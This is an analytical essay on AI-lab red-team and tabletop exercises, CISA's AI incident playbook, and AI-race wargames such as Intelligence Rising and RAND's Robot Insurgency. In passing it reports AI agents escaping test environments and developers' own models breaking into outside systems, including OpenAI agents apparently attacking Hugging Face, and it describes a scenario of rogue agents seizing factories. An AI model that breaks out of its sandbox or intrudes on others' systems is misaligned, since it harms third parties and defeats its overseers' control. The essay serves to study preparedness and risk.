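# Red-team and tabletop exercises in AI labs, and whether their assumptions about adversaries harden into standing plans

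## What the exercises are, and what it means for an assumption to lock in

In red-team and tabletop exercises, people rehearse an attack or a crisis to find out what they would do and whether their plans would hold. The practice began in the military. The *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), a British defence publication from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, traces its modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote the rules of a *Kriegsspiel* (wargame) that the chief of the general staff then introduced to the army. Businesses and emergency services now run such exercises too, as do companies that develop advanced AI. In October 2026, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a report by Axios that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through scenarios in which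 a rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, or power and water supplies.

An exercise needs an adversary, such as a rival developer, a state's intelligence service, a criminal group, or an AI system that its operators no longer control. Whoever writes the scenario has to decide what the adversary can do, and since they rarely know, they make an assumption. The assumption is harmless during the exercise, but it would cause trouble if it passed into a security standard or a crisis playbook and stayed there after the evidence had changed.

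Some people think exercises harden assumptions, because planners who have spent two days fighting an imagined rival start to treat it as the real one. Others think exercises are among the few occasions when people discover that an assumption is wrong. Organisations may also fix their plans because of budget, law and habit, whatever anyone learned in the exercise. There is little public evidence from inside AI companies, so much of the argument relies on an analogy with armed forces that may not hold.

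### Wargames, tabletop exercises and red teams

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition of a wargame. NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation under specific rules and data, and doesn't mention players. Practitioners tend to treat the players as central. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, uses Perla's earlier definition of a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no actual forces, and in which events affect, and are affected by, the decisions of players on opposing sides. Under this definition, if one side locks down its servers, a player on the other side can respond.

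A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants work through a prepared scenario in assigned roles. No one has to play the adversary, because its moves can arrive as written updates. OpenAI's description of its own practice sounds more like a tabletop exercise than a wargame. According to Tom's Hardware, a spokesperson said that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which the company does not treat as inevitable. The two formats overlap, though. Markley (2015), in the US Army War College's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, describes a strategic wargame as a structured, facilitated interaction between experts, which many people would call a tabletop exercise.

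The teams in these games are named by colour. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) says the US military was using "red team" as early as the 1960s for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, with a blue team for the United States. Blue still means one's own side and Red the adversary. White is the control staff, who run the game and rule on outcomes. Weuve and colleagues note that Blue always consists of players, but that the control staff may run Red themselves. This takes fewer people and less time, but it limits the adversary to what the game's designers thought of and leaves the designers or their colleagues to decide whether its actions worked.

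A red team can also criticise its own side's plan without ever playing the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that Israeli intelligence set up such a unit, called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The US Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise cognitive bias and challenge assumptions. In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a doctrine note on red teams. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, summarised it as advice to have independent experts criticise operations while commanders are still planning them. The Army school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In the same year the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) replaced the British guide to independent red teams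 with the idea of a "red team mindset" that anybody can adopt. The worry is that if everybody is expected to have this mindset, nobody in particular will be responsible for challenging plans.

AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" in a different sense. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it broadly as methodically probing a system the way an adversary would, and adds that with generative AI it increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses. *Reality Check* (2025) lists specialists, members of the public and automated programs that generate hostile prompts as possible testers. "Model red-teaming" is a clearer name for this work because it tests a model, whereas a red team that challenges a plan tests a set of beliefs.

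Model red-teaming doesn't test a company's security plans, though a company that does a lot of it may think it does. Suppose testers spend a month trying to make a model write working attack code. They learn a lot about the model, but not whether the company's security plan is right to expect a criminal gang rather than a state, because someone made that choice before the test began. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes a checklist that includes a question about which threat model the activity probes. The answer is an assumption about an adversary, and model red-teaming doesn't test that assumption.

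### Capability, intent and timing

The US Defense Department defines a planning assumption as a specific supposition about the operational environment that planners take to be true, without positive proof, because they cannot continue planning without it. An older definition, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine from the department's dictionary as of 2010, explicitly covered suppositions about either the present situation or the future course of events. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, in Small Wars Journal, contrasts assumptions with facts, which are statements about the present. For example, it is a fact that a rival released a model in March, but an assumption that it will release a better one by December. A company deciding how fast to improve its security may be unable to plan without that assumption.

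Planners are therefore not at fault for making assumptions, but some assumptions affect a plan more than others. General Anthony Zinni, planning for a possible war in Iraq, assumed that the Iraqi government would collapse and that he would need 380,000 troops to provide security and services. His successor, General Tommy Franks, assumed that the government would stay in place after Saddam Hussein had gone, and planned for a much smaller force. According to the article in Military Strategy Magazine, which takes the episode from a history by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, nobody discussed a fallback. The case shows how much one unexamined assumption can change a plan, but it isn't evidence that the assumption came from a wargame.

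Assumptions about an adversary concern its capability, intent or timing. The exercises reported in October 2026 offer an example of an assumption about capability. The Digital Trends article *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, which also relied on Axios, described scenarios built around a cyberattack large enough to disrupt banking, internet connections, electricity or water. A company that plans on a rival developer continuing to train its models while everyone else pauses is making an assumption about intent, because it is predicting what the rival would choose to do, not what it could do. Several industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. That forecast would become a planning assumption about timing if a company scheduled its security work around those dates.

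The distinction matters because some of these assumptions are easier to disprove than others. A test, an incident or, in AI, a single model release can show that an adversary is more capable than the plan supposed. A forecast of a major incident within 12 months has failed if the 12 months pass without one. Assumptions about intent are harder to check. A rival that has never faced a pause has never shown how it would respond to one, and its public statements are weak evidence because it has reasons to shade them. If assumptions do lock in, those about intent should last longest, because there is so little evidence to contradict them. Many real assumptions also combine these kinds. "A state will steal our model within a year" includes claims about capability, intent and timing, and evidence against the date doesn't disprove the other two.

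### From an estimate to a standing plan

Military handbooks describe most of the steps by which an analyst's judgement can become a written rule. The judgement starts in an intelligence estimate, which is used to build a scenario and a game database (the mostly quantitative information treated as given in the game). After the game is played, an after-action report feeds into a playbook or a requirement, and finally into a standing plan. It is an inference that exercises at AI companies feed into their plans in this way. OpenAI's statement to Axios covers only the discussion of scenarios.

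An invented case shows what can happen to the wording along the way.

| Stage | How the assumption reads | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate | A rival could probably match our best model in 6 to 12 months if it obtains enough chips (moderate confidence) | Nothing yet |
| Scenario and game database | Red matches Blue's model in month 9 | The range, the "probably" and the confidence level |
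| Play | Red catches up before Blue finishes its security upgrade | Any reminder that month 9 was an input |
| After-action report | Blue's upgrade came too late against a rival of equal strength | The chips, and the fact that Blue played once |
| Playbook or requirement | Complete security upgrades within nine months | The rival |
| Standing plan | Security upgrades run on a nine-month cycle | Any reason for the number |

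An estimate can lose its qualifications without anyone lying or being careless. The designer has to enter a number in the game database, so they pick one near the middle of the range. Weuve and colleagues suggest keeping quantitative information in the database and qualitative information in the scenario, though they concede that the line can be arbitrary. They do not point out that this separates an estimate's figure from its qualifications, and that the game's calculations use only the figure. Assumptions can also become outdated before the game is played. At the US Army War College, according to Markley, the project team starts defining a game about 100 days before play and fixes the assumptions during that phase, as part of the game's "limitations". With that much lead time, an assumption about AI capabilities can be out of date by the first move.

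Once play begins, participants have to accept the number, because the game can't proceed if everybody keeps disputing its premises. They then work with its consequences for a day or two. This happens even when a game works as intended. The British handbook warns that a single run can teach false lessons, since a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. A reader who was not in the room may take "Red caught up in time" as a finding about the rival, when it only describes what happened in the game.

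A good after-action report restores the caveats, but some sensible practices make that harder. The Army War College's reports do not attribute comments to individuals. This helps people speak freely, but a planner then cannot tell whether a doubt about the nine months came from the one person present who understood chip supply. The college considers a game finished when the team publishes its results. Its wargaming staff do review old games to see whether a changed situation merits a new one, but this review does not correct plans that already cite the old report.

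An assumption becomes hardest to see when it is turned into a requirement. Suppose the forecast "A rival will match us in nine months", which could prove false, is rewritten as "Complete upgrades within nine months". A reviewer looking for doubtful claims about adversaries will pass over the new sentence, because an instruction can't be true or false.

Authority can also lock in an assumption. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US joint doctrine under which subordinates treat the assumptions of higher headquarters as true unless they have proof to the contrary, although they should challenge unrealistic ones. Several staffs planning for the same war need some such rule, but it reverses the burden of proof, so that someone needs proof to remove an assumption that was adopted because proof was lacking.

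In at least one reported case, a caveat disappeared between a review and a plan. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in the Military Strategy Magazine article, wrote that the Obama administration's timetable for Afghanistan relied on four key assumptions, none of which its own strategy review had suggested was likely. One was that the Taliban's sanctuaries in Pakistan would be eliminated or severely degraded. The people who set the timetable may never have heard the review's doubts, or they may have known of them and gone ahead for political reasons; the quoted passage fits either reading. Because this case began with a policy review, it shows that caveats can get lost even when no exercise is involved.

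### A test for lock-in

Lock-in is an assumption's survival in a standing plan after evidence that should have led to its revision. To lay a case of it at an exercise's door, four things have to be true:

1. The exercise supplied the assumption or strengthened it.
2. A plan depends on the assumption.
3. Contrary evidence reached the planners.
4. The planners did not revise the plan when revision was worth its cost.

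Each condition rules out a different explanation for what looks like lock-in from outside. If planners held the assumption just as firmly before the exercise, the exercise did not strengthen it, and the explanation lies elsewhere in the organisation. Showing that the exercise did strengthen it requires a record of what planners believed beforehand, and such records are rare.

How much a plan depends on an assumption matters because plans contain many false assumptions that do no damage. American planners in 2003 also assumed that a force of Iraqi expatriates would help with security. It did not, but this hardly mattered because the force numbered fewer than 1,000. The assumption that Iraqi police and officials would stay at their posts mattered much more, because the coalition would otherwise have to fill hundreds of thousands of jobs.

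Contrary evidence has to reach people who can change the plan. If a company's threat analysts know that a rival has fallen behind but the people who wrote the playbook do not, the company has a communication problem. That needs a different fix, because no procedure for reviewing assumptions will help while the reviewers lack that information.

An outsider can check very little of this. A company's published safety policy may show that a plan depends on some view of its rivals, and successive versions show whether the wording changed. But the planners' beliefs before an exercise, and the reports they received afterwards, are internal. A published assumption that looks outdated is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is far from proof of lock-in.

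### When keeping the plan is reasonable

The condition about cost needs numbers, because otherwise every old assumption looks like lock-in. Suppose that revising a plan costs 2 units, counting staff time, retraining and the confusion of a changeover. If the planners keep the plan and its assumption is false, they lose 20. Suppose also that revising removes that loss entirely. Write $p$ for the probability that the assumption is false. Keeping the plan has an expected cost of $20p$ and revising it costs 2 whatever happens, so revision pays when

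$$20p > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.10.$$

Say the planners start at $p = 0.05$. Keeping the plan has an expected loss of 1 unit, half the loss from revising it, so they are right to leave the assumption alone even though they know it might be wrong. One in twenty such assumptions will still turn out false, and critics will then find a document showing that the planners had doubts. That would not prove lock-in, because the test depends on what the evidence supported at the time.

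Now a report arrives that is four times likelier to appear if the assumption is false than if it is true. The odds that the assumption is false were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The report multiplies them by four:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 4 = \frac{4}{19}, \qquad p = \frac{4}{4+19} \approx 0.17.$$

Keeping the plan now has an expected loss of about 3.5 units, compared with 2 for revising it. If planners have read the report and still leave the plan alone, their persistence is no longer justified and counts as lock-in, even though the assumption is still about 83% likely to be true. A considerably weaker report would also have justified revising the plan, since evidence only a little more than twice as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true would raise $p$ above 10%.

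The verdict depends on the cost of revision. If revising costs 4 units, the threshold rises to 20%, and the same planners with the same report are right to wait. So a dispute about whether an organisation is stuck will often be a dispute about the cost of changing, which is usually estimated by the people who would have to make the change.

The same arithmetic shows how an exercise could cause lock-in even among people who weigh later evidence correctly. Suppose the planners at 5% first play a game in which the control staff have given Red the capability that the plan assumes, and Red uses it and wins. Red would have won whether or not the real adversary has the capability, so the result should leave $p$ at 5%. But if the planners treat the result as four times likelier when the assumption is true, their odds that it is false fall from 1:19 to 1:76, a probability of about 1.3%. When the contrary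 report arrives, they correctly multiply the odds by four, which only brings them back to 5%. They would therefore keep the plan, although the evidence they actually have puts the probability at 17%, which is high enough that they should revise it.

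## Exercises that AI companies hold or join, and the plans that followed

The clearest public evidence of AI companies' exercises comes from an October 2026 news report on executives' private planning and from the records of two exercises that a US government agency ran with companies in 2024. The executives' planning concerns bigger decisions, but only the government exercises led to a public playbook.

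### The "day after" scenarios

The October reports of AI executives rehearsing a catastrophe began with Curi's Axios article of 9 October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). The scenarios open with a catastrophe but are mainly about a revolt that follows, in which the public and politicians turn on AI and its leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and on President Trump for his reluctance to regulate AI. The executives are therefore making assumptions about legislators as well as about whoever, or whatever, causes the disaster.

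Curi does not name the people who described the planning. Other outlets, including Entrepreneur in *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, relied on her article, so their coverage does not corroborate it. OpenAI confirmed only that it conducts preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's confirmation is much narrower than the headline's claim, since preparedness exercises need not involve a hostile Congress.

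Although OpenAI doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, Curi writes that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. Both could be true, because someone can be sure a disaster is coming and still think any particular scenario is unlikely. However, an exercise that starts the day after a disaster has to take the disaster as given, so players practice responding to it but not judging how likely it was.

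Curi describes two ways the expected cyberattack on banking and other essential services might start. A swarm of AI agents (programs that use a model to act with little supervision) could break out of a company's internal testing environment, or a criminal could find an unexpected use for a model that is already available.

A recent case in South Korea gives some support to the criminal version. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, whose findings Curi relays, a hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. This suggests that one person with AI tools can do a lot of damage. It is weaker evidence for the scenarios' trigger, because stealing a bank's records is different from stopping the bank from operating.

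The swarm version is more disputed. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur reported that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". By then, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their own models had gone rogue and broken into outside systems. Those incidents make it hard to argue that agents will stay inside a test environment, but they don't show that agents could take over the internet, which is what Notch doubted.

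It is also unclear whether any exercise gave the executives their view of the threat. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), a repost of Axios' coverage, mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the expected targets. Curi doesn't say when the planning began. The scenarios may have shaped the letter, the letter may have shaped the scenarios, or both may have drawn on the same threat reports. Without a record of what the executives believed beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether the exercises hardened their assumptions about the threat or only repeated them.

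### What the planners assume about Congress

The political assumption is more specific. Curi reports that top AI planners expect Democrats to gain strength in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down, but to run into serious difficulties. She describes an ageing Congress that might not understand the issue well enough to handle it, and an economy so tied to building AI infrastructure that slowing it down could do serious harm. A shutdown also couldn't recall open-weight models people have already downloaded.

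Voters elect the new Congress on 3 November 2026, which will test the first part of this assumption. The insiders forecast a major event within six to 12 months, which would put it between April and October 2027, when that Congress will be sitting. But the election cannot show how Democrats would behave after a catastrophe. Even with majorities in both chambers, they could not shut AI down by themselves, because Trump could veto the bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Curi's account of the planning does not mention the veto.

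Some invented numbers show how little the election result would settle. Suppose planners think there is a 70% chance that Democrats win both chambers, a 60% chance that they would then try to shut AI down after a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that such an attempt would become law. The probability of the whole sequence, given a catastrophe, is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.13.$$

If Democrats win both chambers, the figure rises to $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. A planner might feel vindicated, although a shutdown would still be unlikely by the planner's own numbers. A Democratic defeat would be more informative because it would remove the scenario's starting point. A company that kept preparing for a Democratic shutdown after that would have to explain why.

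Curi's article also contains evidence against the assumption. The companies expect politics to remain fractured even if Democrats control the House and the Senate, but a Democratic aide pointed out to Axios that the parties cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID. Some of the harshest proposals, such as a ban on superintelligence or a pause in advanced development, come from Democrats. Others have support in both parties and parts of the industry, including a bill that would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could switch off all AI systems. A bill with Republican backing is more likely to get past a Republican president, so a company that plans mainly for danger from Democrats could miss the bill with the best chance of passing.

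There is also some reason to distrust the assumption that legislators would be out of their depth. The planning focuses mainly on a race to educate members of Congress, and the assumption supports that effort. According to Curi, company executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the policies that leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. If executives believe that Congress doesn't understand AI, they will see a great need for their own advice. The belief may well be true, but the people in the room have little incentive to challenge it, and none of the legislators whose behaviour they are predicting is reported to have taken part.

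The effect of a wrong forecast about Democrats would depend on how the companies use it. Briefings for members of both parties would remain useful under almost any election result, while a lobbying budget aimed at a few expected committee chairs would depend heavily on the forecast. Curi reports the focus on Congress but not how the companies divide their efforts. The exercises may also have changed nothing, since companies facing regulation lobby legislators anyway.

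### From CISA's exercises to a playbook

The 2024 exercises are better documented. On 13 June that year, the US cyber defence agency CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and from government bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA's list of participants doesn't name Anthropic or Google, but it ends by mentioning other leading technology firms.

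The participants worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information across their organisations. CISA provides the scenario on the page for its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, although Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that the agency had not publicly disclosed the incident. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry, told Axios that the exercise explored the "threats we are seeing now".

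Keeping an exercise close to current threats makes it credible to the security staff who attend and stops the designers from giving the adversary whatever powers suit the plot. But those threats soon become outdated. Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks who took part, said the group also speculated to some degree about how attackers might use AI in future. Neither he nor Romans told Axios what they speculated, so nobody can compare it with what happened later.

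The day after the exercise, CISA announced that it would support a playbook on AI security incidents, due by the end of the year. The playbook was already in development, and Romans told CyberScoop that the agency was using the exercise to lay the groundwork for working with companies. CISA had chosen the kind of document it wanted before it heard what the players thought. This is a sensible way to get a document finished, but it limits what an agency can learn from an exercise. Players who spend four hours practising how to share information will probably find better ways to share it, but they are unlikely to conclude that the problem is something else.

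Later in 2024, CISA held another exercise, this time including companies that were building AI into critical infrastructure, such as energy or water systems. According to CISA, the participants tested a draft of the playbook. They could therefore find faults in a specific text before it became final, which is more useful than discussing lessons in general. CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 and said that the exercise scenarios had helped to refine it. Microsoft and the data company Scale AI hosted the two exercises, in which about 150 specialists took part, according to CISA.

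Comparing CISA's descriptions of the first exercise and the playbook shows how much they have in common.

| | June 2024 exercise | January 2025 playbook |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | A cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system | Incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems |
| The response | Participants practise sharing information and working together | Partners share information voluntarily, and CISA explains what it may do with it |
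| The people expected to act | AI companies, security firms and government agencies | AI providers, developers and adopters, with government and international partners |

The adversary in both exercises is mostly implicit and has to be inferred from participants' comments. In CISA's announcement of the first exercise, a Palo Alto Networks executive described simulating the compromise of a critical AI system, and the chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, called AI applications high-value targets for "threat actors". An IBM executive talked about protecting organisations from AI-based attacks. So the participants were thinking of outside attackers who target AI systems or use them as tools. None of the people quoted suggested that the attacker might be a developer's own model.

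Despite this continuity, the playbook's focus on outside attackers more plausibly came from ordinary cybersecurity practice, as the exercise's did, than from the exercise itself. Everyone CISA invited was normally concerned with outside attackers, and the agency had framed the playbook around security incidents before the exercise began.

### Whether AI incidents need their own playbook

A more contestable premise was that AI security incidents differ enough from ordinary ones to need a separate playbook. Participants told Axios that they do, and CISA designed the exercises to capture information that conventional cybersecurity incidents would not provide.

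Lucas was less sure in *Thoughts*, a set of notes written after taking part in a CISA exercise. Lucas' first impression was that AI is a technique that will spread through fields such as healthcare and finance, which can adapt their existing arrangements for sharing information. On that view, a hospital attacked through its AI software should call the same people it would call about any other attack, and a separate AI procedure might slow its response.

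Those who regard AI incidents as distinct could reply that an AI model can fail in ways an ordinary response team would not recognise. The exercises don't settle the matter, because CISA did not give one group the existing procedures and another the draft playbook, then compare how well they handled the same incident. Several of the participating companies also sell security products for AI, which gives them a commercial reason to regard AI incidents as distinct. Still, the disagreement shows that at least one participant left the exercise questioning its main premise.

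Lucas also thought that "information sharing" was too broad a description of the problem. A cloud provider, a security vendor and a government department hold different information and have different reasons to keep it private, and in a large partnership a company's fellow members may be its customers or competitors. Companies might therefore see sharing as riskier than staying silent. If so, a clear procedure won't help much, because they will know how to share and still decide against it. This would be a problem for the playbook, which relies on voluntary sharing.

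Romans told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company when an AI incident happens, and helped companies work out whom to contact in the government. These contacts may have been the exercise's most durable product, because they are useful whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a state or a runaway model. A contact list goes out of date when people change jobs, but that is easier to notice than a false belief about an adversary.

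### Has the playbook kept up?

In January 2025 CISA called the playbook a "living document", and its director, Jen Easterly, promised regular updates. The public evidence of such updates is weak. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA still stated on its web page about the exercises that it would incorporate their lessons into the playbook, as if the playbook had yet to appear, and still used the working title. CISA could have updated the playbook without updating the page, so the outdated wording shows very little about the playbook itself. But the page had no revised edition or schedule for one.

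The break-ins of 2026 gave CISA good reason to review the playbook. When outsiders attack an AI system, the company that runs it is the victim and can ask for help without admitting to much more than a security failure. When a company's own model breaks into someone else's network, the company is the source of the attack, may be liable for it, and may not know it happened. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. In this case the victim had information that the developer needed, whereas the 2024 exercise centred on an AI system that was itself under threat.

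This doesn't prove the playbook wrong. CISA wrote of incidents "associated with AI systems", which easily covers a model that attacks another company. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their models' break-ins, which counts against the fear that companies will always hide such incidents. But the incidents do suggest that any revision of the playbook should address how a company that finds an intruder should reach the developer of the model responsible when neither of them yet knows whose model it is. The contacts that CISA gathered in 2024 could help if they include the companies whose models are involved. CISA's public list of participants in the first exercise includes OpenAI but not Anthropic.

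The playbook is at most a candidate under the test for lock-in. Its assumption about outside attackers probably did not come from the exercises, its wording may be broad enough to fit the new evidence, and CISA may have revised its working procedures without announcing it. Proving lock-in would require showing that the procedures fail when the developer's model is the attacker and that CISA knew this.

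### What remains private

CISA's first scenario is public, but its page on the series doesn't include the second scenario or an after-action report on either exercise. Without the reports, readers can't tell which parts of the playbook came from what the players discovered and which parts CISA would have written anyway.

The exercises were also meant to find weaknesses in companies' own plans for responding to AI incidents. Any changes that followed are internal. In CISA's June 2024 announcement, Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said that such collaborations benefit the company's work on developing and deploying AI safely, but he did not name anything OpenAI would do differently. People from ten other companies commented in that announcement or the one for the playbook, and none of them named a change either. Press releases are a poor place to look for admissions of weakness,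 so the lack of examples doesn't mean that nothing changed.

Even less is public about the exercises that companies run for themselves. OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold them, but it made no commitments and did not say how often they take place, who chooses the scenarios, or whether anyone has to act on the findings. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it holds similar exercises under another name. Curi's article does not name Google DeepMind, though it refers to other AI companies without identifying them. The scenarios, the after-action reports and any plans that came out of the executives' discussions remain private.

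Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed scenario can show an attacker where the defences are weak. Axios described non-disclosure as standard practice for tabletop exercises. But publishing the assumptions about Congress would not help a hacker, though it might embarrass a company that is trying to win over the legislators concerned.

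## Games about an AI race, and what they assume about rivals

Several research groups have published accounts of games about a race to build advanced AI, and AI company staff and government officials have played some of these games. An assumption about a rival can come from the rules, the script, a facilitator's ruling or the person playing the rival, and the accounts are detailed enough to show which.

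### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise that grew out of role-play sessions researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of its four authors had helped design Intelligence Rising and ran the games.

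The game normally has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a blockade, and it divides its research capacity among AI projects. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens.

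Research follows a four-level "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which others. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which is expected to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On the way there, new AI products create problems such as disinformation or unemployment, which lower a score for global stability unless the players deal with them.

Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. If China tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the facilitator decides whether the theft succeeds using the scores, a dice roll and their own judgement. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

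Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that when research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Spying was common, and companies lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it. In "quite a few" games, the side falling behind attacked the leader. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control chip production. Games in which players paused development early often ended better. But once a team had radically transformative AI within reach, it never delayed deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost all games.

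### Which findings the rules make likely

Some of these patterns follow from the game's design. Its designers write that they built it so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless governments act early. They then report that governments are slow and reactive. That may be true of real governments, but the game can't be evidence for it, because they designed the game to produce that pattern.

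The finding that races end badly also depends partly on arithmetic. If several teams deploy radically transformative AI on the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure). With one team, the chance of a good ending is 70%. With three it is

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34.$$

The odds would halve even if the players were on excellent terms. The rule is a reasonable way to represent a real danger, but that danger comes from the number of separate systems, so the result is not evidence of how rivals behave.

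Broken agreements are a more mixed case. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or defect. Nobody forces a team to cheat, so how often teams cheat is some evidence about the players. But being asked reminds them that they could cheat. The question also comes near the end of the game, when they will never have to deal with the other side again, whereas real governments rarely know which turn is the last.

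The attacks by losing sides have a similar explanation. Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning, so teams have reason to build them up, and by the final turn a team that is behind in research has few uses for them other than attack. A facilitator's ruling can also make conflict more likely. *Beyond human control* (2025), an unsigned article reposted on a blog, describes a session in Paris in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Some analysts would agree, while others might expect China to invest in its own chip industry instead, but the players had to accept the moderator's view of Chinese intentions as fact.

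Other assumptions come from the players. The people playing China and the Chinese company tended to sit and plan their moves together without being told to, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the game's recurring patterns. But most players were from Europe or the United States and were more comfortable playing Western roles, so the pattern is better evidence of how educated Westerners picture China than of how Tencent would treat an order from Beijing. The facilitators made a similar assumption when they required a US attempt to nationalise a company to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts.

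The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain away, because the rules allowed a delay, the facilitator pointed this out, and many players already knew about AI safety and discussed it in their roles. But they had been playing for several hours and wanted to see how the game ended, so their refusal may not show what people would do outside a game.

The game's designers and facilitators acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and because they compared notes along the way, their impressions are not independent. With three facilitators and core rules that hardly changed over the four years, the 43 games are much weaker evidence about China than 43 separate observations would be.

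A result that a designer built in can still be informative. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, partly to shake the players' confidence and partly so that the geopolitics would still look familiar at the end. By 2024 they thought the exaggerated pace had been surprisingly accurate. Their assumption about who would lead the race was less accurate, because the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while start-ups were producing the best systems. The game had dropped this assumption by March 2025, when its company teams were firms like OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

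Running the game also changed the views of its facilitators, who write that it made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Some of that worry must come from watching attacks that their own rules encouraged and whose outcomes they decided. But they also became more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because the people playing China tended to take safety seriously. So if the facilitators came away with a false view of China, it wasn't simply a more hostile one.

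### A playbook for the wrong culprit

Players in Intelligence Rising usually know who their rivals are, but players in an exercise from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, start without knowing. The exercise is part of a series called Day After AGI, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. RAND designed the two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people. The participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

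In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Nobody plays the agents or China, so the adversary can't respond to anything the officials do. RAND's team also chose the culprit because they wanted to study the loss of control over AI, which they thought could do very great damage, although they considered it unclear how it might happen. The culprit's identity in the game is therefore not evidence that a mysterious cyberattack would probably turn out to be the work of a rogue AI.

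The most useful result came from the first turn, when participants did not yet know who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking it for close cooperation.

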